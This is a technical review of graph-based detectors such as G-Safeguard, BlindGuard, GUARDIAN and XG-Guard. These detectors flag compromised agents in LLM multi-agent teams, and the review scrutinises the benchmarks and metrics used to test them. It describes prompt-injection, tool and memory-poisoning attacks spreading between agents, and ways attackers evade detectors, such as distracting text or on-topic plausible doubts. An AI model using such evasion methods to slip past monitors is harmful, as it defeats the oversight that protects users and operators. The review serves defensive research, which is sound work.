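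Applying G-Safeguard to a team with a different structure takes more work. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapts it to a simulated film recommender, in which some agents represent users and others represent films. Links run only between users and films, and they carry embeddings of the agents' recent memories instead of messages. The adaptation kept the network design but repeated the whole training procedure, starting with new labelled attacks.

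### What a cut costs and what comes too late

Cutting an agent's links also removes any useful work it was contributing. A group of identical agents that all answer the same question can manage without that work, but in a team with specialised roles, the next agent may depend on it.

*ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that pass from agent to agent, measured this effect on programming tasks, with teams built in three widely used frameworks. With no attack under way, adding G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks solved from 57.8% to 40.0% in AutoGen, from 60.0% to 46.7% in AgentVerse and from 57.8% to 31.1% in MetaGPT. Since there was no attacker, any agent it cut off was sound. *ACIArena* attributes the losses largely to G-Safeguard's assumptions that all agents have the same profile and that the team decides by majority vote. Wang and colleagues had tested their detector on agents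 with different roles, using a framework called CAMEL, and it recognised over 80% of the attackers, but they did not measure in that experiment whether the team could still do its job.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) also attributes lost accuracy to isolation, but on less direct evidence. In its tests, teams answered 98.9% of common-sense questions correctly when there was no attack. Under attack, they answered 16.1% correctly without a defence and 78.9% with G-Safeguard. The paper's explanation for the remaining gap is that blocked links interrupt the agents' shared reasoning. Some of the gap may instead come from attackers that the detector missed, or from agents that were misled before G-Safeguard blocked the links.

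Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that G-Safeguard can't prevent an attack, and they leave prevention to future work. G-Safeguard works from messages that agents have already sent, so by the time it identifies an attacker, some of the other agents have been compromised. It can then limit further spread, but in a one-way chain, where a false claim can reach the last agent within the first round, there may be little left to stop.

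## How the standard test measures attack success round by round

Wang and colleagues assembled a test to measure how much of an attack G-Safeguard stops, and later work on graph detectors mostly reuses it. Miao and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all adopted its attacks, questions and topologies. The four papers therefore appear to report results from the same experiment, but their figures differ more than one would expect.

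### Questions, attackers and teams

The prompt-injection tests use questions from CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K. The tool attacks come from InjecAgent, and the memory attacks follow PoisonRAG.

A team usually has eight agents, three of them attackers. Miao and colleagues write that they follow G-Safeguard in compromising exactly three. This is a severe attack, because in the classical theory of fault-tolerant computing a group generally needs more than two-thirds of its members to be sound, and here only five in eight are.

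In the prompt-injection tests, the uncompromised agents have no special roles. Their prompt assigns each a number and instructs them to work on the question together. All the agents run on the same model and exchange messages for three rounds in a chain, tree, star or random graph. Round 0 is the opening reply. With GPT-4o-mini on CSQA, the round 0 error rate is 29.06% in the chain, tree and star, which is consistent with the agents writing these replies before exchanging messages.

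### What the percentages count

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. ASR@3 is the rate after three rounds. The published rates seem to exclude the attackers, although the definition doesn't. If three of eight agents were attackers that always gave a wrong answer and were counted, ASR could not fall below 37.5%, but many rates reported without a defence are far lower. In the museum team, if three attackers argue for Tuesdays and two of the five sound agents repeat the claim, ASR is 40% with the attackers excluded.

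Zhou and colleagues use a separate metric from ASR, the system defence success rate (MDSR), to measure whether the team as a whole reaches the right answer. For prompt injection and memory attacks, MDSR is the share of questions that a majority vote gets right. For tool attacks, it is the share of cases in which most agents resist.

Voting helps very little. Zhou and colleagues measured an ASR@3 of 31.7% and an MDSR@3 of 68.3% on CSQA, with G-Safeguard protecting GPT-4o-mini agents in a random topology. If five agents each had an independent 31.7% chance of being wrong, a majority would be right about 81% of the time. The vote was instead exactly as accurate as the average agent, so the agents must mostly have failed on the same questions.

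Miao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both report AUC to measure whether the detector picked out the right agents, which neither rate shows. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacker above a randomly chosen sound agent. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

A detector's AUC can be higher or lower than its catch rate, the share of attackers it flags. Suppose a team of eight agents includes three attackers, and a detector flags two of them and one sound agent. There are 15 ways to pair an attacker with a sound agent. Only the attacker is flagged in eight of these pairs, and only the sound agent in one. In the other six, both or neither are flagged, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUC is therefore 11 out of 15, or 73%, while the catch rate is two out of three, or 67%.

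Nearly all the AUC figures in Miao and colleagues' main comparison fit this calculation for 60 teams of eight. If they did calculate AUC this way, G-Safeguard's 99.11% on CSQA in a random topology means that it missed two of 180 attackers. When they trained it on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, its AUC was between 59.56% and 64.00%, depending on the topology. Under the same assumption, it would have found about half of the attackers, whereas flagging three agents at random in each team would find 37.5%.

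### One chain over three rounds

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that Wang and colleagues measured after each round in a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering CSQA questions.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rise from round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.06% | 38.12% | 44.06% | 45.93% | 16.87 points |
| G-Safeguard | 26.88% | 27.50% | 29.06% | 27.50% | 0.62 points |

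The 29.06% at round 0 came from ordinary mistakes on the questions, not from the attack, because no sound agent had yet read another agent's reply. The attack's spread is the rise from that starting point. This rise was almost 17 points without a defence and less than one point with G-Safeguard. It may include some ordinary errors that agents passed to one another. *NetSafe* measured such errors with a control experiment that had no attacker, but the G-Safeguard results include no such control.

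Wang and colleagues report the benefit as the difference between the two rates at round 3, which is 18.43 points. Of that gap, 2.18 points already existed at round 0, because the protected team happened to make fewer mistakes in its opening replies. The other 16.25 points are the spread G-Safeguard prevented.

The opening replies, at round 0, also give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The defence has not yet acted, so the success rates with and without it should match. They are usually within about three percentage points of each other, but for Llama 3.1 70B in a star under the tool attack they are 49.14% and 38.79%. A difference of a few points at round 3 is therefore weak evidence that the defence has an effect, especially as the tables give no margins of error.

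By round 1, the protected team's attack success rate is already more than ten points lower. G-Safeguard apparently makes its first cut after the opening replies, before the sound agents have read what the attackers wrote. This timing suits the detector because the attackers argue for the wrong answer from the start. An attacker that answered normally at first and changed its answer in round 2 would be a harder test.

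### Where G-Safeguard worked and where it failed

G-Safeguard lowered ASR@3 in all 40 combinations of model and topology on CSQA and MMLU, by about 22 percentage points on average. Only three of the 40, all with DeepSeek-V3, match the abstract's claim that G-Safeguard recovers over 40% of performance under prompt injection. DeepSeek-V3 was especially easy to mislead. In a random topology on CSQA, its ASR rose from 23.75% to 76.25% without the defence and ended at 32.18% with it. G-Safeguard protected Llama 3.1 70B less completely, and that model's ASR in the chain topology still rose from 25.08% to 35.33%.

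Among the larger teams, the result with 65 agents was the most striking. Without a defence, ASR rose from 9.62% at round 0 to 32.69%, 44.62% and finally 50.77%. With G-Safeguard, it rose from 6.92% to 8.46%, 9.62% and finally 11.54%. The final ASR was therefore 39.23 percentage points lower with the defence, and the rise from round 0 was 36.53 points smaller.

| Agents | No defence, round 0 | No defence, round 3 | G-Safeguard, round 0 | G-Safeguard, round 3 |
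|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 25.93% | 0% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 26.66% | 0% | 3.04% |
| 50 | 0% | 23.00% | 0% | 3.50% |
| 65 | 9.62% | 50.77% | 6.92% | 11.54% |
| 80 | 0.31% | 22.81% | 0.31% | 2.19% |

The 65-agent team is the only one that made many mistakes in its opening replies, and its undefended rate at round 3 is about twice that of any other size. Something besides the number of agents probably differed in that run, perhaps the difficulty of the questions. The other four sizes, where the gap at round 3 was between 19.50 and 25.93 points, are better evidence that a detector trained on eight agents still works in a bigger team.

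The attacks hardly spread on GSM8K. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini's ASR in the chain rose only from 11.25% to 15.42%. In half of the 20 combinations of model and topology, the sound agents made fewer mistakes after three rounds with the attackers than before. This may be partly because agents can check calculations themselves. But the attackers in the mathematics tests also only contradict the other agents instead of arguing for a particular wrong answer, so the low rates on GSM8K don't show that mathematics is a safer task.

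The tool attack produced both the best results and the worst. With GPT-4o-mini in the chain, ASR@3 was 36.54% without a defence and 2.69% with G-Safeguard. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was higher under the defence in every topology:

| Topology | No defence, round 3 | G-Safeguard, round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20.83% | 29.16% | +8.33 points |
| Tree | 25.86% | 29.31% | +3.45 points |
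| Star | 16.67% | 25.00% | +8.33 points |
| Random | 17.50% | 24.16% | +6.66 points |

Any one of these increases could be due to chance, but four in the same direction are less likely to be. In the undefended chain, the rate stayed at 20.83% from round 1 onwards, while in the protected chain it kept rising. The detector may have caused the increases by cutting off uncompromised agents whose replies had been helping their neighbours to resist.

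GPT-4o-mini also had two advantages here. The detector had learned from its conversations, and the test uses only injections that had already failed against GPT-4o-mini. Its ASR at round 0 was therefore about 3%, compared with 50% for Llama 3.1 70B in the chain. A defence that only cuts messages between agents cannot help an agent that obeys the hidden instruction in its opening reply.

G-Safeguard also protected Claude 3.5 Haiku poorly against the memory attack. In the chain, the model's ASR rose from 13.45% to 38.60% with the defence, mostly in the last round, and reached 50.88% without it. Comparing only the final rates gives a reduction of 12.28 points but does not show how far the attack still spread.

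Some of the reductions that Wang and colleagues print beside the rates are wrong. For GPT-4o-mini in the tree on MMLU, they print 20.79 points, but the rates, 29.72% and 18.53%, differ by 11.19 points. For GPT-4o-mini in the chain under the memory attack, they print 33.58 points, but the rates, 18.13% and 9.95%, differ by 8.18 points.

Some of the rates also have problems. On MMLU in the chain, the undefended figures for DeepSeek-V3 in rounds 1 to 3 are within 0.01 points of those for Llama 3.1 70B, which looks like a copying error. The paper's largest reported reduction for a chain on MMLU, 33.23 points, depends on these figures. For DeepSeek-V3 in the chain under the tool attack, the main results show no change, but the round-by-round results show an increase from 42.67% to 50.88%.

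### Telling the detector how many attackers there are

G-Safeguard gives each agent its own probability, so it can be used without knowing how many attackers there are. But in tests with three attackers, Pan and colleagues use Miao and colleagues' rule of always flagging three agents.

With this rule, a detector that ranks the agents perfectly finds every attacker and never cuts off a sound agent. But once it has flagged the three attackers, it has no flags left for infected agents.

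Miao and colleagues used a fixed number rather than a cut-off because some of the older detectors in their comparison can give nearly every agent a high score, so a cut-off could stop all communication. Choosing a separate cut-off for each detector might also favour one over another. They did test their own detector, BlindGuard, with a cut-off of 0.5. In five of eight comparisons on CSQA, ASR@3 changed by less than 1.5 points. In the other three, it rose by between 5 and 6.4 points; in a star network under the memory attack, for example, it went from 9.33% to 15.67%.

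Knowing the number of attackers helped BlindGuard in some settings, but not in most. Operators have more need to know how many sound agents a detector would cut off when there is no attack, and a test in which every team has three attackers can't measure that.

### Four baselines for one setting

All four papers report ASR@3 for undefended GPT-4o-mini agents in a random topology. No defence is involved, so the figures ought to be close.

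| Questions | Wang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 54.23% | 42.00% | 59.3% | 38.00% |
| MMLU | 38.83% | 41.00% | 41.0% | 44.67% |
| GSM8K | 17.92% | 14.48% | 18.0% | 19.33% |
| InjecAgent | 26.16% | 39.78% | 67.5% | 32.38% |
| PoisonRAG | 14.62% | 24.67% | 38.3% | 27.00% |

They agree fairly well on MMLU and GSM8K. But on CSQA the highest is more than 20 points above the lowest, and on InjecAgent and PoisonRAG it is more than two and a half times the lowest.

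Small samples account for some of the variation. Most of Zhou and colleagues' MDSR figures are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that each setting was tested on 60 questions. A rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about six percentage points. That could explain much of the variation on CSQA, but hardly the difference between 26.16% and 67.5% on InjecAgent.

Two sets of graphs described as "random topology" can also differ greatly in how many messages an agent reads, because Wang and colleagues generated graphs with anywhere from 20% to 100% of the possible links. The model may also have changed between experiments. Pan and colleagues point out that companies can update the models behind their services without notice. Most of the later papers begin their tables at round 1 or give only round 3, so readers cannot tell whether the teams of agents started with different error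 rates or were misled to different degrees.

The defended rates also differ between papers. With G-Safeguard, ASR@3 on CSQA in this setting was 29.37% in the original paper, 31.7% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, 19.00% in Miao and colleagues' and 18.67% in Pan and colleagues'. A new detector with an ASR@3 of 25% would beat G-Safeguard in only two of the four papers. G-Safeguard's reductions in ASR@3 are more consistent, at 19 to 28 percentage points. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons across papers, although each team ran the rival methods itself and had an interest in the outcome.

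### Benchmarks built for multi-agent systems

The standard test leaves out much of what makes real agent teams useful, such as specialised roles and a final product that several agents build together. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (June 2025) called for test suites designed for multi-agent systems, which would allow comparisons across architectures, communication patterns and kinds of attack.

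*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), published that November, is one such suite. It has five teams of four agents, one each for education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each agent in a team has a different job. In the legal team, for example, the jobs are research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. Each team faces ten cases of each of six attacks, 300 in all, and the suite also includes 100 harmless tasks to check that the teams still work. The attacks include direct and indirect injection, false claims of authority, and agents that collude or contradict one another. A direct injection succeeds if an agent calls the malicious tool named in the injected instruction, so the benchmark measures what agents do as well as what they write.

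*ACIArena*, from April 2026, is larger, with 1,356 cases and 28 attacks on six existing frameworks. It keeps only tasks complicated enough to need several agents, because a single sound agent could solve an easy task and hide the damage. It also assumes one malicious agent instead of three. *ACIArena* defines ASR differently, as the share of tasks in which the attacker achieves the intended goal, judged by the team's final response, so its ASR figures can't be compared with those from the standard test.

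To measure propagation, *ACIArena* makes each agent malicious in turn and averages the resulting success rates into an index, giving more weight to agents further from the final response. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time from an agent one link away and 30% of the time from an agent two links away. The second result counts twice as much as the first, so the index is 40%. A high value means that attacks often succeed even from distant agents, but the index doesn't measure success in each round.

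In one experiment, *ACIArena* repeated the same attack on a fixed topology and changed only the agents' role descriptions. The attack succeeded almost every time with some descriptions and mostly failed with others. Results from the standard test, which uses eight agents without roles, may therefore be a poor guide to a team with the same topology but different jobs.

G-Safeguard did less well on this benchmark. On programming tasks, it reduced attack success in AutoGen, AgentVerse and MetaGPT when the attacker wanted to hijack the task or extract private information. When the attacker only wanted the team to fail, it made no difference in AutoGen, and attack success rose from 60.44% to 74.67% in AgentVerse and from 79.56% to 92.89% in MetaGPT. This fits the earlier finding that G-Safeguard made these teams worse at their tasks even when nobody was attacking them.

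A low ASR can also mean that the agents are incompetent. CAMEL had the lowest attack success of the six frameworks on *ACIArena*, but with GPT-4o-mini it solved only 14.44% of the programming tasks even without an attack. Its agents may have failed to carry out the injected instructions for the same reason that they failed at most of the programming tasks.

A test that judges only the final outcome can miss a compromised agent, because a later check may block the harmful action and the test would then count the case as a successful defence. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a "judgment bypass rate", which records whether the attacked agent itself was compromised. In the paper's four-agent team, the software could contain a compromised agent's behaviour even when the models' judgment had failed.

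The models in all these tests are old. *ACIArena* uses GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and cites cost as the reason for not testing GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In September 2026, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* still used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each attack, it reports the highest success rate among the three models, so its figures are worst cases rather than averages.

A newer model can be more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. Zhou and colleagues repeated the standard test with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and more recent model than GPT-4o-mini. In the undefended random topology, its ASR@3 under the tool attack was 14.3%, compared with 67.5% for GPT-4o-mini. On CSQA, where the attackers argue for a wrong answer, its ASR@3 was 79.3%, compared with 59.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

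## May to December 2025: detectors trained without labelled attacks

G-Safeguard needs labelled attacks for training, and most operators have none. A detector trained on past attacks also gets worse over time if attackers keep adapting to the defences in place, as the later defence *OpenEvoShield* (2026) assumes they do. Three detectors released between May and December 2025, GUARDIAN, BlindGuard and XG-Guard, train without labelled attacks. They learn what a team's messages normally look like, then flag the agents whose messages fit that pattern worst.

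### GUARDIAN: flagging replies that are hard to reconstruct

In *GUARDIAN*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025) treat a conversation as a graph that changes over time. They released the method in May and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent gets a new point in every round, with an embedding of its reply. Arrows run from each reply to the agents that read it in the next round. In the museum chain, the spread of the wrong day would show up as a path of arrows starting at the first agent.

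The detector compresses this graph into shorter lists of numbers and then tries to rebuild the latest round from them. A two-layer graph neural network processes each round, and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the rounds. One decoder then rebuilds the embeddings and another predicts which links exist. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

Loss = α · mean of ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + (1 − α) · (link loss)

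Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of agent *i*'s reply and *x̂*ᵢ is the rebuilt version. The link loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted links and the real ones, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. The compressed version has limited room, so it mostly keeps what the replies have in common. An unusual reply is therefore rebuilt with a large error, which gives its agent a high anomaly score.

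A second term in the training loss, based on information bottleneck theory, pushes the compressed version to keep only what helps to predict the outcome of the discussion. Zhou, Wang and Yang use it to derive a limit on the flow of information between agents, and conclude that this prevents errors from cascading. Their proof applies the data processing inequality, according to which compressing a reply cannot add information to it, in the wrong direction. Even a correct limit would apply to the embeddings inside the detector, not to the messages the agents send one another.

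After each round, GUARDIAN removes the agent with the highest score and continues training on the conversation so far, excluding removed agents. It therefore needs no separate collection of clean conversations, but an attacker's messages are part of the training data until GUARDIAN removes the attacker. This may do little harm with one attacker among four agents, but three among eight could make the attack look normal.

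In one published example, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN first removed the attacker. The other three still disagreed, so it removed an agent that had made an honest mistake, and the last two agreed on the right answer.

The main tests used four agents without specialised roles and 100 questions from each question set, in three runs. In the test closest to *NetSafe*, one agent argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the team's final answer was right. MATH is a set of competition problems. The last column gives the average number of language model calls GUARDIAN's team made per question.

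| Model and questions | Debate without defence | DyLAN | GUARDIAN | Calls with GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 70.2% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 45.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 4.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 42.2% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 5.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 32.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% | 6.45 |

DyLAN is a framework that selects the most useful agents for a task and stops the discussion once they agree. It is not a security defence, yet these two steps alone produced most of the improvement over an ordinary debate. GUARDIAN's discussions also seem to have stopped early. With four agents, 4.17 calls is barely more than one each, so most of the GPT-4o discussions probably ended with the opening replies, before GUARDIAN had removed any agents. GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN in those tests was less than two points, which is within the margin of error for 100 questions. The lead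 was largest, at 8.6 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MATH, where the discussions ran longest and removing agents had more chance to help.

The same call counts cast doubt on a second test, in which an attacker tampers with messages between the first and second rounds. On MMLU with GPT-4o, GUARDIAN's teams averaged 3.36 calls, fewer than one per agent. If that count is complete, few discussions lasted long enough for the attack to happen.

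Using the history of the conversation helped GUARDIAN little. A simpler version that uses only the current round was about 1.5 points less accurate on average when one agent argued for a wrong answer. In a test of honest errors on MATH, the simpler version did better by 4.4 points in teams of six agents and by 7.7 points in teams of seven.

Zhou, Wang and Yang also report how often the removed agent was at fault, giving more weight to early rounds. This weighted rate ranged from 67% to 95%. It was highest on FEVER, a set of claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking evidence, on which the GPT-3.5 Turbo teams were right only about a third of the time. If an honest mistake counts as a fault, as it did in the published example, almost any removal from such a team would count as a success.

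The GUARDIAN paper does not report attack success rates or compare GUARDIAN with G-Safeguard, so its results can't be compared with those from the standard test. Results for DOMINANT, an older detector for graphs in general that also scores each point by its reconstruction error, are a partial substitute. Miao and colleagues ran DOMINANT on the standard test, and its AUC on CSQA in a random topology was 46.67%, slightly worse than guessing. GUARDIAN might do better because, unlike DOMINANT, it uses the conversation's history and retrains after each round.

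### BlindGuard: random noise in place of attacks

Miao and colleagues released BlindGuard in August 2025 and published it at ACL in July 2026. It trains only on conversations without an attack and uses artificial attackers in place of real ones.

BlindGuard first turns each agent's reply into an embedding, *x*ᵢ, and builds three lists of numbers from these embeddings:

hᵢ(own) = xᵢ

hᵢ(neighbours) = Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ xⱼ

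h(team) = (1/N) Σₖ xₖ

zᵢ = g( hᵢ(own) ‖ hᵢ(neighbours) ‖ h(team) )

The first list covers the agent's own reply, and the second is a weighted sum over its neighbours, where *Â*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between agents *i* and *j*. The third is the average over all *N* agents. A small neural network, *g*, merges the three lists into one embedding, *z*ᵢ. The team average is the same for every agent, so it is useful only as a baseline to compare each agent with. That baseline matters when several attackers write to one another and therefore match their neighbours.

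To create an artificial attacker, BlindGuard picks a sound agent and adds noise to its embedding:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α ‖xᵢ‖ · ε / ‖ε‖

Here ε is a random list of numbers, and dividing it by its length leaves only a direction. The noise is α times as long as the original embedding. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the original. At α = 0.8, the value that Miao and colleagues chose, the altered embedding therefore points about 39 degrees away from the original, and the two have a cosine similarity of about 0.78. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and equals 1 if they match exactly.)

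The noise doesn't correspond to any sentence an attacker might write. Miao and colleagues argue that it resembles the direction in which real attacks differ from normal replies, but their formula makes every direction equally likely. The strength of the noise, α, matters more. In a random topology on CSQA, BlindGuard's AUC was 52.4% with α at 0.03, between 72.9% and 75.1% with α from 0.3 to 0.8, and 62.7% with α at 10. The artificial attackers hardly differ from normal agents when the noise is weak, and are too easy to recognise when it is very strong.

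Training then uses a contrastive loss, which draws similar examples together and pushes different ones apart:

Loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σⱼ log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / ( exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ) ]

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ. The index *j* runs over *P*ᵢ, the set of other agents of the same kind as agent *i* (sound or artificially altered), and *k* runs over the agents of the opposite kind. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar pairs. The loss is small when agents of the same kind have similar embeddings and agents of different kinds do not. Miao and colleagues preferred this approach to a yes-or-no classifier, which might learn to recognise the noise and then miss real attacks.

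In use, BlindGuard adds no noise. An agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to the whole team, with the sign reversed:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Suppose three of the eight agents in the museum team are attackers that argue for Tuesdays. Two agents that name the same day have a similarity of 0.9, and two that name different days have a similarity of 0.3. Each sound agent then scores −0.69 and each attacker −0.54. BlindGuard flags the attackers because their scores are higher. But if two sound agents adopt the wrong day, the three that still say "Mondays" become the minority and score −0.54. The rule of always flagging three agents would then cut off the agents that are right. BlindGuard reduces this risk by acting straight after the opening replies, before the agents have read one another's messages.

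### Results beside G-Safeguard

The next table compares the two detectors in the standard test, which uses GPT-4o-mini agents in a random topology. Miao and colleagues treat G-Safeguard's results as an upper limit for detectors trained without labelled attacks.

| Attack and questions | ASR@3, no defence | ASR@3, BlindGuard | ASR@3, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard | AUC, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
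| Prompt, CSQA | 42.00% | 30.00% | 19.00% | 75.11% | 99.11% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 41.00% | 26.67% | 19.00% | 85.33% | 99.11% |
| Prompt, GSM8K | 14.48% | 6.44% | 3.79% | 75.56% | 99.11% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | 39.78% | 17.69% | 5.14% | 79.56% | 98.22% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 24.67% | 6.67% | 7.00% | 82.67% | 98.67% |
| Memory, CSQA | 24.00% | 8.67% | 5.00% | 75.56% | 95.56% |

BlindGuard lowered attack success in every row, but in the first row its reduction was about half of G-Safeguard's. If the AUC again comes from flagging three agents in each of 60 teams, BlindGuard found 124 of the 180 attackers in that row and wrongly flagged 56 other agents, while G-Safeguard found 178 of the attackers.

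The missed attackers keep writing in later rounds, and their effect depends on how easily they persuade the other agents. Miao and colleagues repeated the first test with Qwen3-8B, a smaller and more persuadable model.

| Agents' model | Defence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 32.0% | 37.7% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | BlindGuard | 24.3% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
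| GPT-4o-mini | G-Safeguard | 19.0% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 40.7% | 63.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BlindGuard | 29.0% | 41.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | G-Safeguard | 18.7% | 19.3% | 21.0% |

Attack success hardly rose between rounds with G-Safeguard for either GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-8B. With BlindGuard, the attack kept spreading after round one, and its success rose by 5.7 points with GPT-4o-mini and 17 points with Qwen3-8B.

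BlindGuard came closest to matching G-Safeguard on CSQA in the star, where it reduced ASR@3 from 50.33% to 22.00%, compared with 19.33% for G-Safeguard. Some of this success may be accidental. In one case that Miao and colleagues describe, BlindGuard wrongly flagged a sound agent at the hub. This still stopped the attack, because the outer agents in their star can reach one another only through the hub, but it would also have blocked the outer agents' correct answers.

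Much of the detector's ability comes from the anomaly score alone. Removing the trained network, so that the score compares the original embeddings, lowered the AUC by only one to five points on CSQA with memory attacks. With prompt attacks, training helped considerably in the chain and star topologies (from 66.22% to 85.78% in the star), but the untrained version did slightly better in the random topology, at 77.78% against 75.11%.

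Miao and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to fool a detector. In the first, some attackers add irrelevant text to draw attention away from the others. ASR@3 in the random topology was 17.6% with BlindGuard and 19.7% with G-Safeguard, a difference too small to support the claim that BlindGuard is more robust. In the second, attackers imitate the reasoning behind the right answer while defending the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, so the imitation did not hide them. However, in an analysis of individual errors, BlindGuard missed attackers that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, as one would expect of any detector that relies on attacks looking unusual. It also flagged benign agents for setting out a calculation in an unusual way.

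### Training on one attack and testing on another

The case for BlindGuard depends mainly on types of attack that are missing from a detector's labelled training data. Miao and colleagues tested this by training G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and then using it against memory attacks, with CSQA questions for both. They trained BlindGuard on the attack-free conversations from the prompt-attack set.

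| Topology | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard | ASR@3, G-Safeguard | ASR@3, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 59.56% | 73.33% | 19.00% | 9.00% |
| Tree | 60.44% | 78.67% | 16.70% | 8.00% |
| Star | 64.00% | 75.56% | 10.67% | 7.33% |
| Random | 60.44% | 78.22% | 13.33% | 13.33% |

When G-Safeguard trained on memory attacks, its AUC against them was between 93.78% and 96.44%, so training on a different attack had lowered its AUC by more than 30 points. As expected, BlindGuard did about as well as in the main comparison, since it had trained on neither attack. These results are good evidence that G-Safeguard learned features of one attack rather than of attacks in general.

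The effect on attack success is less consistent. In the random topology, BlindGuard found many more of the attackers, but ASR@3 was the same with both detectors. BlindGuard's ASR@3 in that topology was 8.67% in the main comparison and 13.33% in this comparison, although its AUC was slightly higher in this one. A gap of three or four points, like the one in the star, could therefore be chance. The gaps of about nine and ten points in the tree and the chain are more convincing.

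The test covers only one change of attack. Prompt and memory attacks both lead an agent to argue for a wrong answer to the same questions, and an unfamiliar attack could differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

### XG-Guard: looking at single words

BlindGuard, like G-Safeguard, reduces a whole reply to one embedding, so a few suspicious words can go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues designed XG-Guard to use the individual words as well. They released it in December 2025 and published it at the same conference as BlindGuard. Three of its authors also worked on BlindGuard, so the comparison between the two is not independent.

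XG-Guard embeds each agent's whole reply and each token in it. A graph neural network adds information from neighbouring agents at both levels. It then adds back the original embedding so that averaging over the surrounding agents doesn't hide an attacker's own features.

Next, XG-Guard averages the embeddings of all agents to get the conversation's "theme", computing one theme for replies and another for tokens. It scores each agent by its distance from the reply theme and by the average distance of its tokens from the token theme. Because each conversation has its own themes, the detector does not need a single definition of normal for every subject.

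During training, XG-Guard learns to match each agent to the theme of its own conversation and to separate it from the theme of another, randomly chosen conversation. This teaches the detector to judge whether a reply belongs to the discussion, not whether it is true. An agent that wrongly argues that the museum closes on Tuesdays is still on topic, so the detector probably catches such agents by the way they argue.

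The final step combines the two scores, after rescaling both to a common range:

score = s(reply) + Cov( s(reply), s(tokens) ) · s(tokens)

Cov is the covariance between the two levels' scores. If the two levels tend to rank the agents in the same order, the covariance is positive and the token scores reinforce the reply scores. If the rankings are unrelated, it is close to zero and the token scores have little effect. If the rankings tend to be opposite, it is negative and the formula reverses the token scores. The reversal is needed because a few striking words from the attackers can pull the token theme towards the attack, which makes the sound agents look like the exceptions.

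Word-level scores raised XG-Guard's AUC by eight to ten points in two tests, but only when it combined them with the reply scores in this way. For the tool attack in a random topology, the AUC was 98.67%. It fell to 90.67% without the word-level scores and to 47.91%, slightly worse than guessing, with a simple average of the two scores. On CSQA with prompt attacks, the three figures were 90.67%, 80.36% and 79.64%.

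The same calculation shows why a reply was flagged. Multiplying each token's distance from the theme by the covariance gives its contribution to the score, and an operator can see the highest-scoring words highlighted in the reply. In two published examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases in which an agent pressed the others to accept an answer or asked for personal details. It also highlighted some punctuation marks, because the text encoder mixes the meaning of nearby words into them. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the highlights help an operator tell a real attack from a false alarm.

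In their version of the standard test, XG-Guard beat BlindGuard on AUC in all 24 combinations of attack and topology. These are the results for the random topology:

| Attack and questions | AUC, BlindGuard | AUC, XG-Guard | ASR@3, BlindGuard | ASR@3, XG-Guard | ASR@3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 75.11% | 90.67% | 25.00% | 25.00% | 18.67% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 84.44% | 92.89% | 22.33% | 21.33% | 19.33% |
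| Prompt, GSM8K | 74.22% | 98.67% | 14.33% | 10.33% | 9.67% |
| Tool, InjecAgent | 80.44% | 98.67% | 16.55% | 6.57% | 6.16% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 81.78% | 99.56% | 12.33% | 6.33% | 3.67% |
| Memory, CSQA | 73.33% | 95.56% | 20.33% | 0.67% | 4.00% |

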